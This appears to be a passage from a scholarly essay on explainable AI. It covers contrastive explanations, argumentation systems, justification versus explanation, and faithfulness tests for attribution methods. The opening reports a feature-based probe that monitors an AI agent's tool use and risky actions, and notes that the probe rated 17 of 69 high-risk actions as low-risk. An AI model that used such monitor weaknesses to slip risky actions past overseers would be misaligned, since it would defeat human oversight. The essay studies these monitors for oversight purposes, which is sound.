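They tested the probes on public data with two openly available models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The tool probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, compared with about half the time for guessing. The risk probe was right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS, only slightly better than the 88.8% a monitor would have scored by calling every action low-risk, since 876 of the 987 actions were. Of the 69 high-risk actions, the probe recognised 49 and rated 17 as low-risk.

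Simpler probes, applied directly to the activations, were more accurate on the same data. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the version with features because an auditor can see what contributed to a warning. Some features are informative, such as those for passwords and account logins, which were among the signs of high risk. An auditor would learn little from others, such as the features labelled as numbers and as legal and formal language, which were among the strongest signs that GPT-OSS needed a tool.

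Tatsat and Shater also tested the probes by removing features. Removing the ten strongest features changed the GPT-OSS tool probe's verdict on 4 of 10 steps, while removing 200 from Gemma's changed only 1 of 10. These tests altered the probe's input but not the agent, whereas Lindsey and colleagues altered the model itself and saw its answer change. As Tatsat and Shater acknowledge, the tests show which features the monitor relies on, but not whether those features cause the agent to act. A bank could use the monitor's warning to hold a payment for review, but the reviewer would still have to find out why the agent had tried to make it.

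## Explanation as an answer to a person's question

A feature attribution, a scorecard or a traced circuit can be accurate and still not answer what someone asked. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. He concluded that most AI researchers had relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. In his terms, showing someone the causes of an output is only causal attribution, while an explanation also has to fit the person's question and what they already know.

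### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Philosophers call the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil. The right answer depends on the foil, which people often leave unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

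The refused loan applicant could have several foils in mind:

| Her question | An answer that fits |
|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me instead of lending? | You have both a low income and recent defaults. With only one of these, you would have got the loan. |
| Why did you refuse me but lend to my brother, who earns the same? | You have recent defaults and he does not. |
| Why did you refuse me now, when you lent to me two years ago on the same income? | You have missed repayments since then. |

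Miller takes the rule behind such answers from the philosopher Peter Lipton. An answer should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Low income is absent from the last two answers because the brother and her earlier self share it. The foil works like the baseline in SHAP, so a program could take its baseline from her question instead of from a technical convention.

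To do this, the program has to identify the foil. It can ask, but many people will only want to know why they were turned down. Lipton showed that treating that question as "why refused rather than not refused?" would require a list of every cause. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default foil, so the program would compare a patient diagnosed with glaucoma, an eye disease, with typical people who do not have it. People also differ in which comparisons they like. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) analysed written comments from 698 participants. There, a comparison with the user's own earlier situation seemed more relevant because it "relates to me more and compares less with others".

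### Choosing causes

Even a short story about a fatal car accident can involve more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people explain the accident with only a few. They tend to pick what was abnormal. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals seem a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch. People also favour causes that someone could have controlled. In one experiment that Miller describes, a man stops at a bar, meets several delays outside his control and gets home too late to save his wife. When asked what they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar.

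A credit model with 14 inputs should therefore come with an explanation that names one or two of them. If most of the bank's applicants have low incomes, the bank might tell a refused applicant, "We refused you because of the repayments you missed in March." Listing all 14 inputs could lead the applicant to underestimate the ones that mattered. When psychologists asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, those who were also given irrelevant facts made less extreme predictions, as if the extra facts had diluted the useful one.

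People also prefer causes to statistics. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. For the same reason, "applicants like you have an 80% risk of not repaying" is a poor answer to the loan applicant. A better answer is "You missed two repayments in March, and your income leaves you little to catch up with."

The model supports only half of that sentence. The bank can run the model again without the defaults and confirm that they raised her score. The model learned from past loans that low income combined with defaults goes with high risk, but it didn't learn why. The remark about catching up is a claim about her finances, and the bank needs other evidence for it.

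### Explanation as conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton separated finding a cause from conveying it to someone. The second task is a conversation, he argued, so it should follow the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice set out for cooperative talk. Applied to the loan, Grice's four maxims mean roughly this:

- **Quality:** say only what you believe and have evidence for. This rules out rationalisations.
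- **Quantity:** say as much as she needs and no more.
- **Relation:** keep to what bears on her question.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly. "Recent defaults" is better than "φ = 0.3".

People seem to do this without instruction. In an experiment that Miller cites, participants read a police report about an assault in a school fight and explained the assault to a partner. They chose causes they thought the partner did not know. A program that did the same would give the loan officer and the applicant different answers. The officer has both facts on the screen and may only need to hear that the combination adds a further 0.2. The applicant knows what she earns but may not know that the bank has defaults on her record.

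The philosopher Douglas Walton divided such conversations into three stages. In the opening stage, someone asks for an explanation and the two sides establish what needs explaining. In the explanation stage, one side offers an account and the other asks about it. In the closing stage, they find out whether the person who asked has understood the account. Walton recommended checking this with questions, since people can think they understand when they do not.

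Suppose the applicant asks the bank's program why it refused her when her brother got a loan on the same income. The program answers that her record contains recent defaults and his does not. She asks which defaults, and it lists two missed payments on a credit card in March. She replies that she has never had that card. The program passes her objection to a member of staff and tells her that without the defaults her score would be 0.4, low enough for a loan. To check that she understands, it asks what would happen if the defaults turned out to be hers but she found a better-paid job. She answers, correctly, that she would still get the loan.

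Her remark about the card turned the explanation into an argument. The psychologists Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar illustrated the difference with the sentence "The water is hot because the central heating is on." It explains why the water is hot to a listener who already knows that it is, but for a listener who doubts it, the same sentence is an argument that the water must be hot. Once the applicant disputes the defaults, the bank must show that they are hers before it can use them to explain the refusal.

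### Reasons that a user can attack

Argumentation-based systems are designed for such disputes. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind, in which each claim is a point in a diagram and each link between two claims marks support or attack. Every claim starts with a weight between 0 and 1, and links can have weights too. A formula calculates each claim's strength by adjusting its starting weight for the claims that support or attack it.

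Researchers have proposed several formulas. In one called DF-QuAD, a claim with starting weight w, one supporter of strength S and one attacker of strength A has the strength

w + (1 − w)(S − A) if S is at least A, and w − w(A − S) otherwise

Suppose the claim "refuse the loan" starts with a strength of 0.5. "The applicant has recent defaults" supports it with a strength of 0.8, and "she repaid an earlier loan on time" attacks it with a strength of 0.4. The support exceeds the attack by 0.4, so the strength of "refuse the loan" rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The applicant then attacks the claim about defaults with a letter from the card company, to which the bank gives a strength of 0.9. The claim about defaults falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The attack on "refuse the loan" now exceeds the support by 0.32, so its strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.34. She has contested the result without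 changing the formula, and anyone can see that her objection lowered the claim's strength from 0.7 to 0.34.

Yin and colleagues point out that an explanation read off such a diagram is faithful by definition, because the diagram computes the result. That is true only if the bank really uses the diagram. A diagram drawn afterwards to represent a neural network would be a post-hoc explanation like any other. Faithfulness also doesn't show that the weights are right. Someone has to decide that a letter is worth 0.9, and a different choice could reverse the result.

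Arguments also have to suit the case. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts complained that the program offered the same types of argument for every patient, whether the case was simple or ambiguous. The experts mixed types when they explained a diagnosis themselves, for example by listing the supporting symptoms and adding that the patient was a typical case. They would also prefer not to use the program's explanations with a colleague.

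### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 Miller went further and questioned whether a system should recommend anything. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the usual approach "recommend and defend", because the system gives an answer and then explains why it is correct. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, shows the evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the user. The loan officer might see options to lend the full amount, lend less, or refuse. The screen would list the missed repayments as evidence for refusing and the earlier loan repaid on time as evidence against it.

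Designers have adapted the idea in several ways. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes one system that gives radiologists evidence for and against the AI's advice, and another that shows users only the evidence against the answer they prefer. Yin and colleagues propose ranking the options by the strength of the arguments. In their simplified medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a drug that opens the airways gets 0.31. If one option clearly ranked first, the ranking would be hard to distinguish from a recommendation.

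In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested the proposal on 290 people from the UK. Each participant saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. One group worked alone. Three groups got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these saw only the recommendation, one saw it with an explanation, and one saw it with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

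Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so Benk and Miller looked at how much evidence people required before they accepted a theme:

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and F is the share of false themes that they accept. Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with 0 at 50%. A positive c means that the person demands a lot of evidence and so misses real themes more often than they accept false ones.

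| Help from the AI | Change in c compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration | −0.21 |
| Exploration only | −0.09 (not significant) |

Recommendations made people accept themes on less evidence, and the group that also got an explanation shifted most. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, because measuring accuracy alone would not reveal it. The unaided group had a c of about 1.16, so even the largest shift left people cautious and brought their two kinds of error closer to balance. A lower standard of evidence means more false accusations in a criminal investigation, the setting that inspired the experiment, but it might correct excessive caution in other work.

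The case for dropping the recommendation is also weaker than it may appear from the table. The gap between −0.09 and −0.19 is small relative to the uncertainty of about 0.06 in each figure. The group without recommendations took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group that got only a recommendation. The participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, so the experiment cannot show what loan officers or doctors would do.

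### What different audiences want

If an explanation has to answer a person's question, different people should want different explanations, and studies in medicine mostly support this. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output in their daily work, while the AI experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures.

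Doctors and patients differ less sharply. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study using clinical scenarios in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. This fits Miller's account, since a patient may want to know what would have led to a different diagnosis. However, the stand-ins were only imagining an illness, and real patients may have different questions.

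Satisfaction is also a poor guide to understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reviews two studies of counterfactual explanations. In one, the explanations raised satisfaction and trust but did not help people predict what the AI would do. In the other, they improved people's predictions but did not reliably make people more confident.

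People's preference for explanations also depends on what they would have to give up for them. In a survey of 170 physicians, 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them whether they would give up accuracy for it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* put that choice to two citizens' juries, groups of laypeople, and got a very different result. The paper suggests that patients are used to relying on someone else's judgement, whereas physicians are accountable for their decisions and may want to explain them. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) had 275 Spanish health professionals rate imaginary AI systems, and explainability affected their trust about six times as much as stated accuracy did. The ratio depends on how widely the scenarios varied each factor, but it suggests that a persuasive explanation could lead health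 professionals to trust an inaccurate system.

### Intuitive explanations and faithful ones

Freiesleben and König reject the idea that people should get the explanations they find intuitive. The main objection to this approach is that a designer who aims at intuitive appeal can end up making explanations more plausible but less faithful. An experiment among Miller's own sources shows how this could happen. People had to explain a patient's symptoms by either one disease or several separate ones, and many chose the single disease even when they had figures showing that the combination was more likely.

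Miller partly concedes the point, writing that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win someone's trust, though the explainer then has a different goal from the person who wants to understand. A bank that chose its explanations this way would be giving its customers rationalisations.

Tuning explanations to people's preferences can also remove a fact that a person needs. Some participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* disliked explanations because of the features they mentioned, especially demographic ones. A program tuned to such ratings would learn to leave out race. The Black students in Wachter and colleagues' example would then lose their evidence that the network used race.

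Designers also cannot count on users to notice a bad explanation. Half of the 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) trusted false diagnoses from an AI that provided explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that fluent explanations of wrong advice misled laypeople but not experienced physicians, so the evidence on how well expertise protects people is mixed.

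Choosing among causes need not distort them. A letter that cites only the applicant's defaults becomes accurate once it includes the comparison: "We lend to other people with your income, but you have recent defaults." Miller, again following Lipton, notes that a contrastive question can have a complete answer that leaves out most of the causes. The listener's preferences can decide the comparison, the order and the wording, as long as the cause named is one that made the difference.

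A short, true answer can leave out too much. In a study of song recommendations that Miller describes, people liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. Explanations that covered all the causes but got some wrong gave people a better idea of how the system worked, though they trusted it less. An applicant who only gets a letter can't ask follow-up questions to fill the gaps.

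## Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

A refused loan applicant who knows the bank's rule can still ask why the rule is a good one. The developers of medical expert systems met the same problem in the 1970s. Their programs could show which rules they had applied, but not why those rules were sound.

### Rules without reasons

MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on infections, used if-then rules. When it prompted the doctor for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that required it. The doctor could then follow the chain of reasoning up to the program's main goal by typing WHY repeatedly.

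In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay on why one simple MYCIN rule was so hard to understand. The rule concerned the antibiotic tetracycline and children under seven. Doctors avoid giving young children the drug because it can permanently stain their growing teeth. MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule, but the rule did not mention teeth. To justify the rule, a doctor needs both that medical fact and the judgement that avoiding stained teeth is worth giving up a useful drug.

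In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey found that MYCIN's rules linking symptoms to diagnoses were compressed versions of what doctors know about diseases. Justifying a rule required that deeper knowledge, which MYCIN did not contain.

### A dose of digitalis

William Swartout tried to put the missing knowledge into the program. He worked on a program that gave advice on digitalis, a drug that steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in doses only slightly above the useful ones. In 1979 he had medical students and other trainees use the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

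The adviser's explanations were its code translated into English. For a patient with high blood calcium, it reported that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added the condition to a list of reasons. A doctor could read every step without learning why calcium mattered. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had needed the medical reasons to write the code, but the program could run without them.

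His solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the adviser itself and kept a record of its reasoning. To write the rule about potassium, it went through four steps:

1. It started from the goal of administering digitalis and derived a narrower goal, anticipating poisoning.
2. It looked up a general principle for that goal: if a patient has a condition that adds to a drug's dangers, give less of the drug.
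3. It searched a store of medical facts for conditions that fitted the principle. Low potassium was one, because both low potassium and too much digitalis encourage other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm.
4. It filled in the principle with these facts, which gave the rule that the adviser should reduce the dose of digitalis if the patient's potassium is low.

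When the adviser asked for the potassium level and the doctor asked why, XPLAIN built its answer from this record. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) traces each sentence of the answer to its source. The first sentence stated the goal of anticipating poisoning, the next two gave the causal facts, and the last gave the rule. When the doctor then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

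This answer is both an explanation and a justification, because the facts about the heart led XPLAIN to write the rule and are also good reasons for lowering the dose. But they do not determine how far to lower it. XPLAIN prompted the developer for the numerical weights it needed, so its record contains no argument for them. The bank's threshold of 0.5 needs a separate defence for the same reason.

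A bank that uses a neural network has no such record, because nobody derived the network's parameters from facts about borrowers. Even a complete record would not prove that a rule is correct, since a mistake in the medical facts would produce a bad rule with a plausible justification. In the 1970s, Clancey's team thought of such a record as objective evidence that a rule was correct. By 1993, he saw it as a designer's rationale, which helps later readers understand why someone wrote the rule and improve it.

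### Competing definitions

For Swartout, a justification explains why a program's actions are reasonable according to the principles of its field. Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton's 2017 survey of explanation and justification in machine learning used a looser definition, later adopted by Miller, in which the reasons for a decision need not describe how it was reached. With this definition, one can justify the output of an opaque model, which Swartout's method could not do, but the definition does not specify what makes a decision good.

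According to Tajouri and colleagues, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer hold that an explanation describes the system, while a justification measures the outcome against an external norm, such as a law or an ethical rule.

Kolářová and Schmude look at the institution instead of the single outcome. They define justifications as descriptions of the norms and values that guide a system's deployment, as distinct from generated text that merely rationalises one output. Their example is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sample justification gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm someone. Another lists the ethical principles behind the system's development. A jobseeker could use both to judge the system, but they would not tell her why she received her own rating.

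Tajouri and colleagues define a justification as reasons that the affected person can find reasonable, which need not include an outside norm. Muralidharan and Savulescu define it as something that helps someone understand why a decision is correct. Correctness depends on the standards that suit the case, which for a medical treatment include the patient's own values.

| Definition | What the justification supplies | What the refused applicant might hear |
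|---|---|---|
| Biran and Cotton, Miller | Any good reason for the decision | Most people in your position fall behind with repayments. |
| Henin and Le Métayer | An outside norm that the decision meets | Credit rules forbid us to lend when debts exceed 45% of income. |
| Kolářová and Schmude | The values behind the use of the system | We use the model to treat applicants alike and to avoid unaffordable loans. |
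| Tajouri and colleagues | Reasons she can find reasonable | After rent, you would have too little left for the instalments. |
| Muralidharan and Savulescu | The facts that make the decision correct | You could not afford the instalments, and a default would cost you more than a refusal. |

The definitions differ most when the applicant rejects the norm. If a credit rule forbids the loan but she thinks the rule is unfair, Henin and Le Métayer could call the refusal justified, while Tajouri and colleagues would say that the bank has not yet given her a reason she can accept. Tajouri and colleagues' definition has the opposite weakness, because a trusting applicant might accept a bad argument. They try to prevent this by asking what a reasonable person could accept, even one who dislikes the outcome. That test is better than the one they use elsewhere, which is whether the recipient agrees,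 because a persuasive person could win agreement to almost any decision.

### Four ways to defend the refusal

Tajouri and colleagues also distinguish four models of giving reasons, based mainly on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of action and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman's theory of argument. Each model can serve to explain a decision or to justify it. For the loan, they could work like this:

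| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The network gave you 0.8, and we refuse anyone who scores 0.5 or above. | Our analysts tested the model on past loans, and its estimates were accurate. |
| Norm-oriented | We chose the threshold to comply with a rule on affordable lending. | The refusal complies with that rule. |
| Expressive | Our managers chose the threshold because they wanted to limit losses. | You told us that you want to stay out of serious debt, and this loan would put that at risk. |
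| Communicative | We will answer your questions until you understand how the two facts combined. | We will discuss whether the missed payments should count so heavily, and reconsider if you have the better argument. |

The technical justification will probably mean little to the applicant. Even if she understands it, she cannot infer from an accurate estimate of her risk how much risk a bank should accept.

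A norm-oriented explanation has to name the norm the designers actually followed, while a norm-oriented justification can cite any norm the decision complies with, even one they never considered. This gives the bank more norms to choose from, but a legal refusal can still seem unfair to the applicant.

The expressive row shows how much the two uses can differ. The explanation gives the managers' motive, while the justification is based on something the applicant cares about. Both could be true, as long as the bank does not present the justification as the managers' motive.

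Tajouri and colleagues consider the communicative model the strongest when the two sides' interests diverge, because neither side's values settle the matter in advance. It also takes the most resources, and the French universities they studied had too few staff to hold such conversations with rejected applicants. The discussion must also be able to change the decision, so a loan officer without the authority to overrule the AI model could offer the applicant only a communicative explanation.

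### Discovery and justification

In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew a similar contrast between the context of discovery, or how someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, or the grounds for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of experimental evidence, and the daydream does not count for or against it.

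In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) applies the contrast to credit scoring. He places technical explanations in the context of discovery and argues that consumers need the context of justification. His main analogy is a judge, who may be influenced by intuition or bias but whose written judgment has to rest on law and evidence. Nobody expects the judgment to describe the judge's neural activity or wandering thoughts, but Górski thinks explanations of AI often offer the equivalent.

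Górski's comparison with expert witnesses is more useful to a bank. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but a court cannot justify a ruling just by saying that an expert reached the same conclusion. Likewise, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal by citing the credit score. Górski wants the bank to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and to argue logically from them to the refusal, without formulas or numerical weights.

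He supports this with studies of how people react to the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. Lawyers were shown a text with the passages that had most influenced a model highlighted. They did not know how to interpret the highlighting, since they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. This is a good reason not to give customers tools made for developers, but it is not a reason to reject every explanation. For example, "You would have got the loan without the recent defaults" contains no weights, and Górski himself writes that such explanations can help people contest a decision or change the result.

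The analogy with judges is also limited, because courts do consider some facts from the context of discovery. A judge with a financial stake in a case must withdraw from it, however good the written reasons would have been.

### Cases with one and not the other

If the two notions are separate, a decision should be able to have either one, both or neither. The loan refusal can illustrate all four cases:

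| | The bank gives good reasons for refusing | The bank gives no good reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **The bank shows how the refusal came about** | It discloses its rule and shows that past borrowers with both problems usually fell behind. | It discloses its rule, but the defaults on her record belong to someone else. |
| **The bank does not show how it came about** | Nobody can follow the network, but the officer shows that the instalments would exceed what she has left after rent. | It says only that the computer refused her. |

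A hospital algorithm studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019 shows how a decision can be explained without being justified. The algorithm allocated extra care according to patients' expected medical costs. Researchers could see how it calculated the costs, but they could not learn from this whether costs were a good basis for allocating care. At the same expected cost, Black patients were sicker than white patients. If care should go to those who need it most, the algorithm gave Black patients too little.

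Górski describes a case with neither an explanation of the output nor a justification of the decision. In the Netherlands, opaque risk scores contributed to discrimination against families who claimed childcare benefits. Officials relied on the scores because the "computer said so" and could get no further insight into them.

### Why a view of the algorithm may not help

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that the hospital case is typical. Models use proxies, such as cost, that correlate with the facts that make a decision correct, such as medical need, but they rarely use those facts themselves. Inspecting the algorithm shows which proxies it uses and how it calculates them. To find out whether the decision is correct, someone still has to work out what should count and whether the proxies track it.

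The two philosophers imagine a system of two models. The first is opaque and recommends a decision. The second, trained on relevant subjects including moral philosophy, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument need not match how the first model reached its recommendation. A person reads the argument and then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

They test this idea on an invented patient, Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and would see little point in living if he could not enjoy eating, though he does not clearly see how this bears on his choice. His doctor, Susan, favours chemotherapy. The AI recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with the facts that matter in his case.

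An explanation would tell Susan that ethnicity affected the recommendation, and she might reject good advice for that reason. A justification would remind her how much food matters to Dave, which she had overlooked. It would help her less to know that the AI is usually more reliable than she is. She has checked her own reasoning and found nothing wrong, so she cannot tell whether this is one of the rare cases when the AI is mistaken.

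One objection is that reliability should count for more than arguments. Suppose model A is right 99% of the time but outputs only answers, while model B is right 80% of the time and outputs an argument with each answer. If they disagree, it seems Susan should follow A. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that B's argument might contain decisive evidence that A is wrong in this case.

A calculation shows how good the argument would have to be. If the question has two possible answers and the models make their errors independently, the chance that A is right when they disagree is

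(0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 0.96

The odds in favour of A are about 25 to 1. B's argument would make them even only if arguments like it appeared about 25 times as often when B is right as when B is wrong. A proof that Susan can check might meet that standard, but a fluent essay would not if B writes equally fluent essays for its wrong answers.

Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that people can fall for bad arguments. They answer that developers can make a model reliable as well as able to justify its output. They also argue that people are better at finding mistakes in other people's arguments than at producing sound ones themselves, which is why scientists rely on peer review.

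### Fairness and the right to challenge

Supporters of transparency say it helps people detect unfair treatment. Muralidharan and Savulescu test this claim on procedural fairness, which requires treating relevantly similar cases alike. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, and tells him it requires 720. But the bank usually refuses similar white applicants only when they score below about 660. Either standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a loan officer who sees one case at a time notices nothing wrong.

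Their remedy is a regular audit that compares the bank's stated reasons across many cases. They argue that inspecting the algorithm would not be enough, because even a fair one may use race. In a society with a history of racial injustice, race can help predict repayment in ways that no other available fact captures. They therefore think a bank can use race and still be procedurally fair, although the outcome may be unjust.

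This is the hardest part of their argument to accept. When two applicants have the same income, debts and record and differ only in race, critics of the bank dispute that the difference is relevant. The case for audits does not depend on this part of the argument, however. An auditor who finds that the bank lent to white applicants with scores of 680 can show that it treated Sam differently, whatever the algorithm contains. The scores and decisions are enough to show this, though the stated reasons make the double standard explicit.

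They also argue that fairness depends on what the loan officer does, not on what happens inside the algorithm. Suppose an officer refuses everyone who scores below 700, and the algorithm gives that cutoff as its reason but actually uses 710 for Indian applicants. If no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710, the officer has treated everyone alike. If one scores 705 and the algorithm recommends refusal, the stated reason does not apply, and the officer can approve the loan. This protects applicants only if the officer checks the stated reason against the file every time.

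They make a similar argument about challenging decisions. A decision is open to challenge if it fails to meet the right standards, and how the algorithm reached its output does not change those standards. The influence of Dave's ethnicity on the recommendation does not by itself give him grounds for complaint, since palliative care is still best for him. Sam does have grounds, because the bank cannot reconcile its reasons for refusing him with its treatment of similar applicants.

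But Sam sees only his own letter, and that letter is perfectly reasonable. To make his case, he would have to know about the other applicants. If he learned from an explanation that he would have got the loan had he been white, that would not prove the refusal wrong on Muralidharan and Savulescu's view, but it would give him a strong reason to demand the audit.

### Planning and trust

People may also want to know how an algorithm works so they can get a better result next time. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that this knowledge can be useless. If the algorithm penalises Sam for being Black, he cannot change that, and someone who needs a loan can seldom raise his income quickly to make up for it. If the system justified its recommendations, the officer would see that there was no good reason to refuse him. Sam would only have to meet reasonable standards, such as a decent credit record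 and a sufficient income.

A justification might give Sam the wrong advice about how to change the algorithm's output. They say this does not matter because a person makes the decision, but that is true only if the officer is willing to overrule the algorithm. If officers nearly always follow it, Sam could do everything in the letter and be refused again. A counterfactual explanation would then have served him better.

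The paper first asks whether an AI can be trustworthy at all. Some philosophers hold that trustworthiness requires goodwill, which present AI systems lack even when they are transparent. Others hold that it requires only reliability, which transparency does not increase. The paper argues that a justification can make a person and machine more reliable together, because an argument for a wrong answer must contain a false statement or a faulty step, which an expert may spot. It cites evidence that language models invent more falsehoods when asked to defend something untrue.

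This argument depends on experts who can find the mistake, and many of the physicians in Wagner and Schlippe's study did not. The result shows that expertise is not a sufficient safeguard, but it does not refute Muralidharan and Savulescu, because the explanations in that study were not written arguments.

They also argue that people trust a decision more when the person making it takes responsibility for it. If two mechanics are equally skilled, people trust the one who promises a refund if the repair fails more than the one who doesn't, because the first takes responsibility for the work. A doctor can take responsibility for following an AI's advice only if she can judge whether to accept it. Reasons for the treatment help her judge, but a list of the algorithm's inputs may not.

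Muralidharan and Savulescu conclude that AI guidelines should require justifiability instead of transparency. Kolářová and Schmude also want institutions to give justifications, but would keep explanations as well. They warn that without the facts an explanation provides, an institution could tailor its justifications to satisfy readers while its system discriminated against them.

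## Do explanations describe what the model did?

An explanation can expose a tailored justification only if it is faithful to the model. Anyone can check an explanation of the bank's four-term formula by hand. But nobody has a list of the true reasons for a neural network's output to compare an explanation with, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

### Deleting inputs

If a fact mattered to a score, removing it should change the score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight tests that build on this idea. Two of the best known apply to explanations that pick out a set of facts, R:

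Comprehensiveness = score with all the facts − score without R

Sufficiency = score with all the facts − score with R alone

High comprehensiveness counts in the explanation's favour, because it means the score fell when the chosen facts were removed. Low sufficiency is also good, because it means those facts alone nearly reproduce the score.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose another bank's model starts at 0.2 and adds 0.2 for a low income. It also adds 0.4 if the applicant has recent defaults, a court judgment for debt, or both. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.8.

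| Explanation | Score without this fact | Comprehensiveness | Score with this fact alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent defaults | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Low income | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Low income is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and the defaults are the better one by sufficiency. Both figures are correct. The defaults alone raise the score most of the way, but clearing them would not help the applicant while the judgment stands.

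A single test can also give opposite results. Infidelity applies to attributions:

Infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

In the original loan example, the refused applicant's gradients were 0.4 for each fact and her SHAP shares were 0.3 each. Removing one fact lowers her score by 0.4, which matches its gradient, while removing both lowers it by 0.6, which matches the sum of the SHAP shares. An evaluator who removes one fact at a time will therefore prefer gradients, and one who removes both together will prefer SHAP.

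With images, the evaluator must also choose a replacement for the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking depended heavily on the replacement. They proved that this happens even with a linear model, where integrated gradients is among the best methods if the evaluator replaces deleted values with zeros, but plain gradient saliency is among the best if the evaluator adds random noise instead.

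The reverse test, insertion, starts from an image with no content and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the score came from images very unlike those the network had trained on. A method can score well because of how the network responds to these unfamiliar images, which is little evidence of how it handled the real one.

### Randomising the model

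Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoided the replacement problem by changing the network instead of the picture. They overwrote the learned parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. In another test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

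Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its maps, but the pattern of positive and negative values was soon unrelated to the original.

Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without access to the network. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird", so people who judge maps by eye can easily approve one that has nothing to do with the model.

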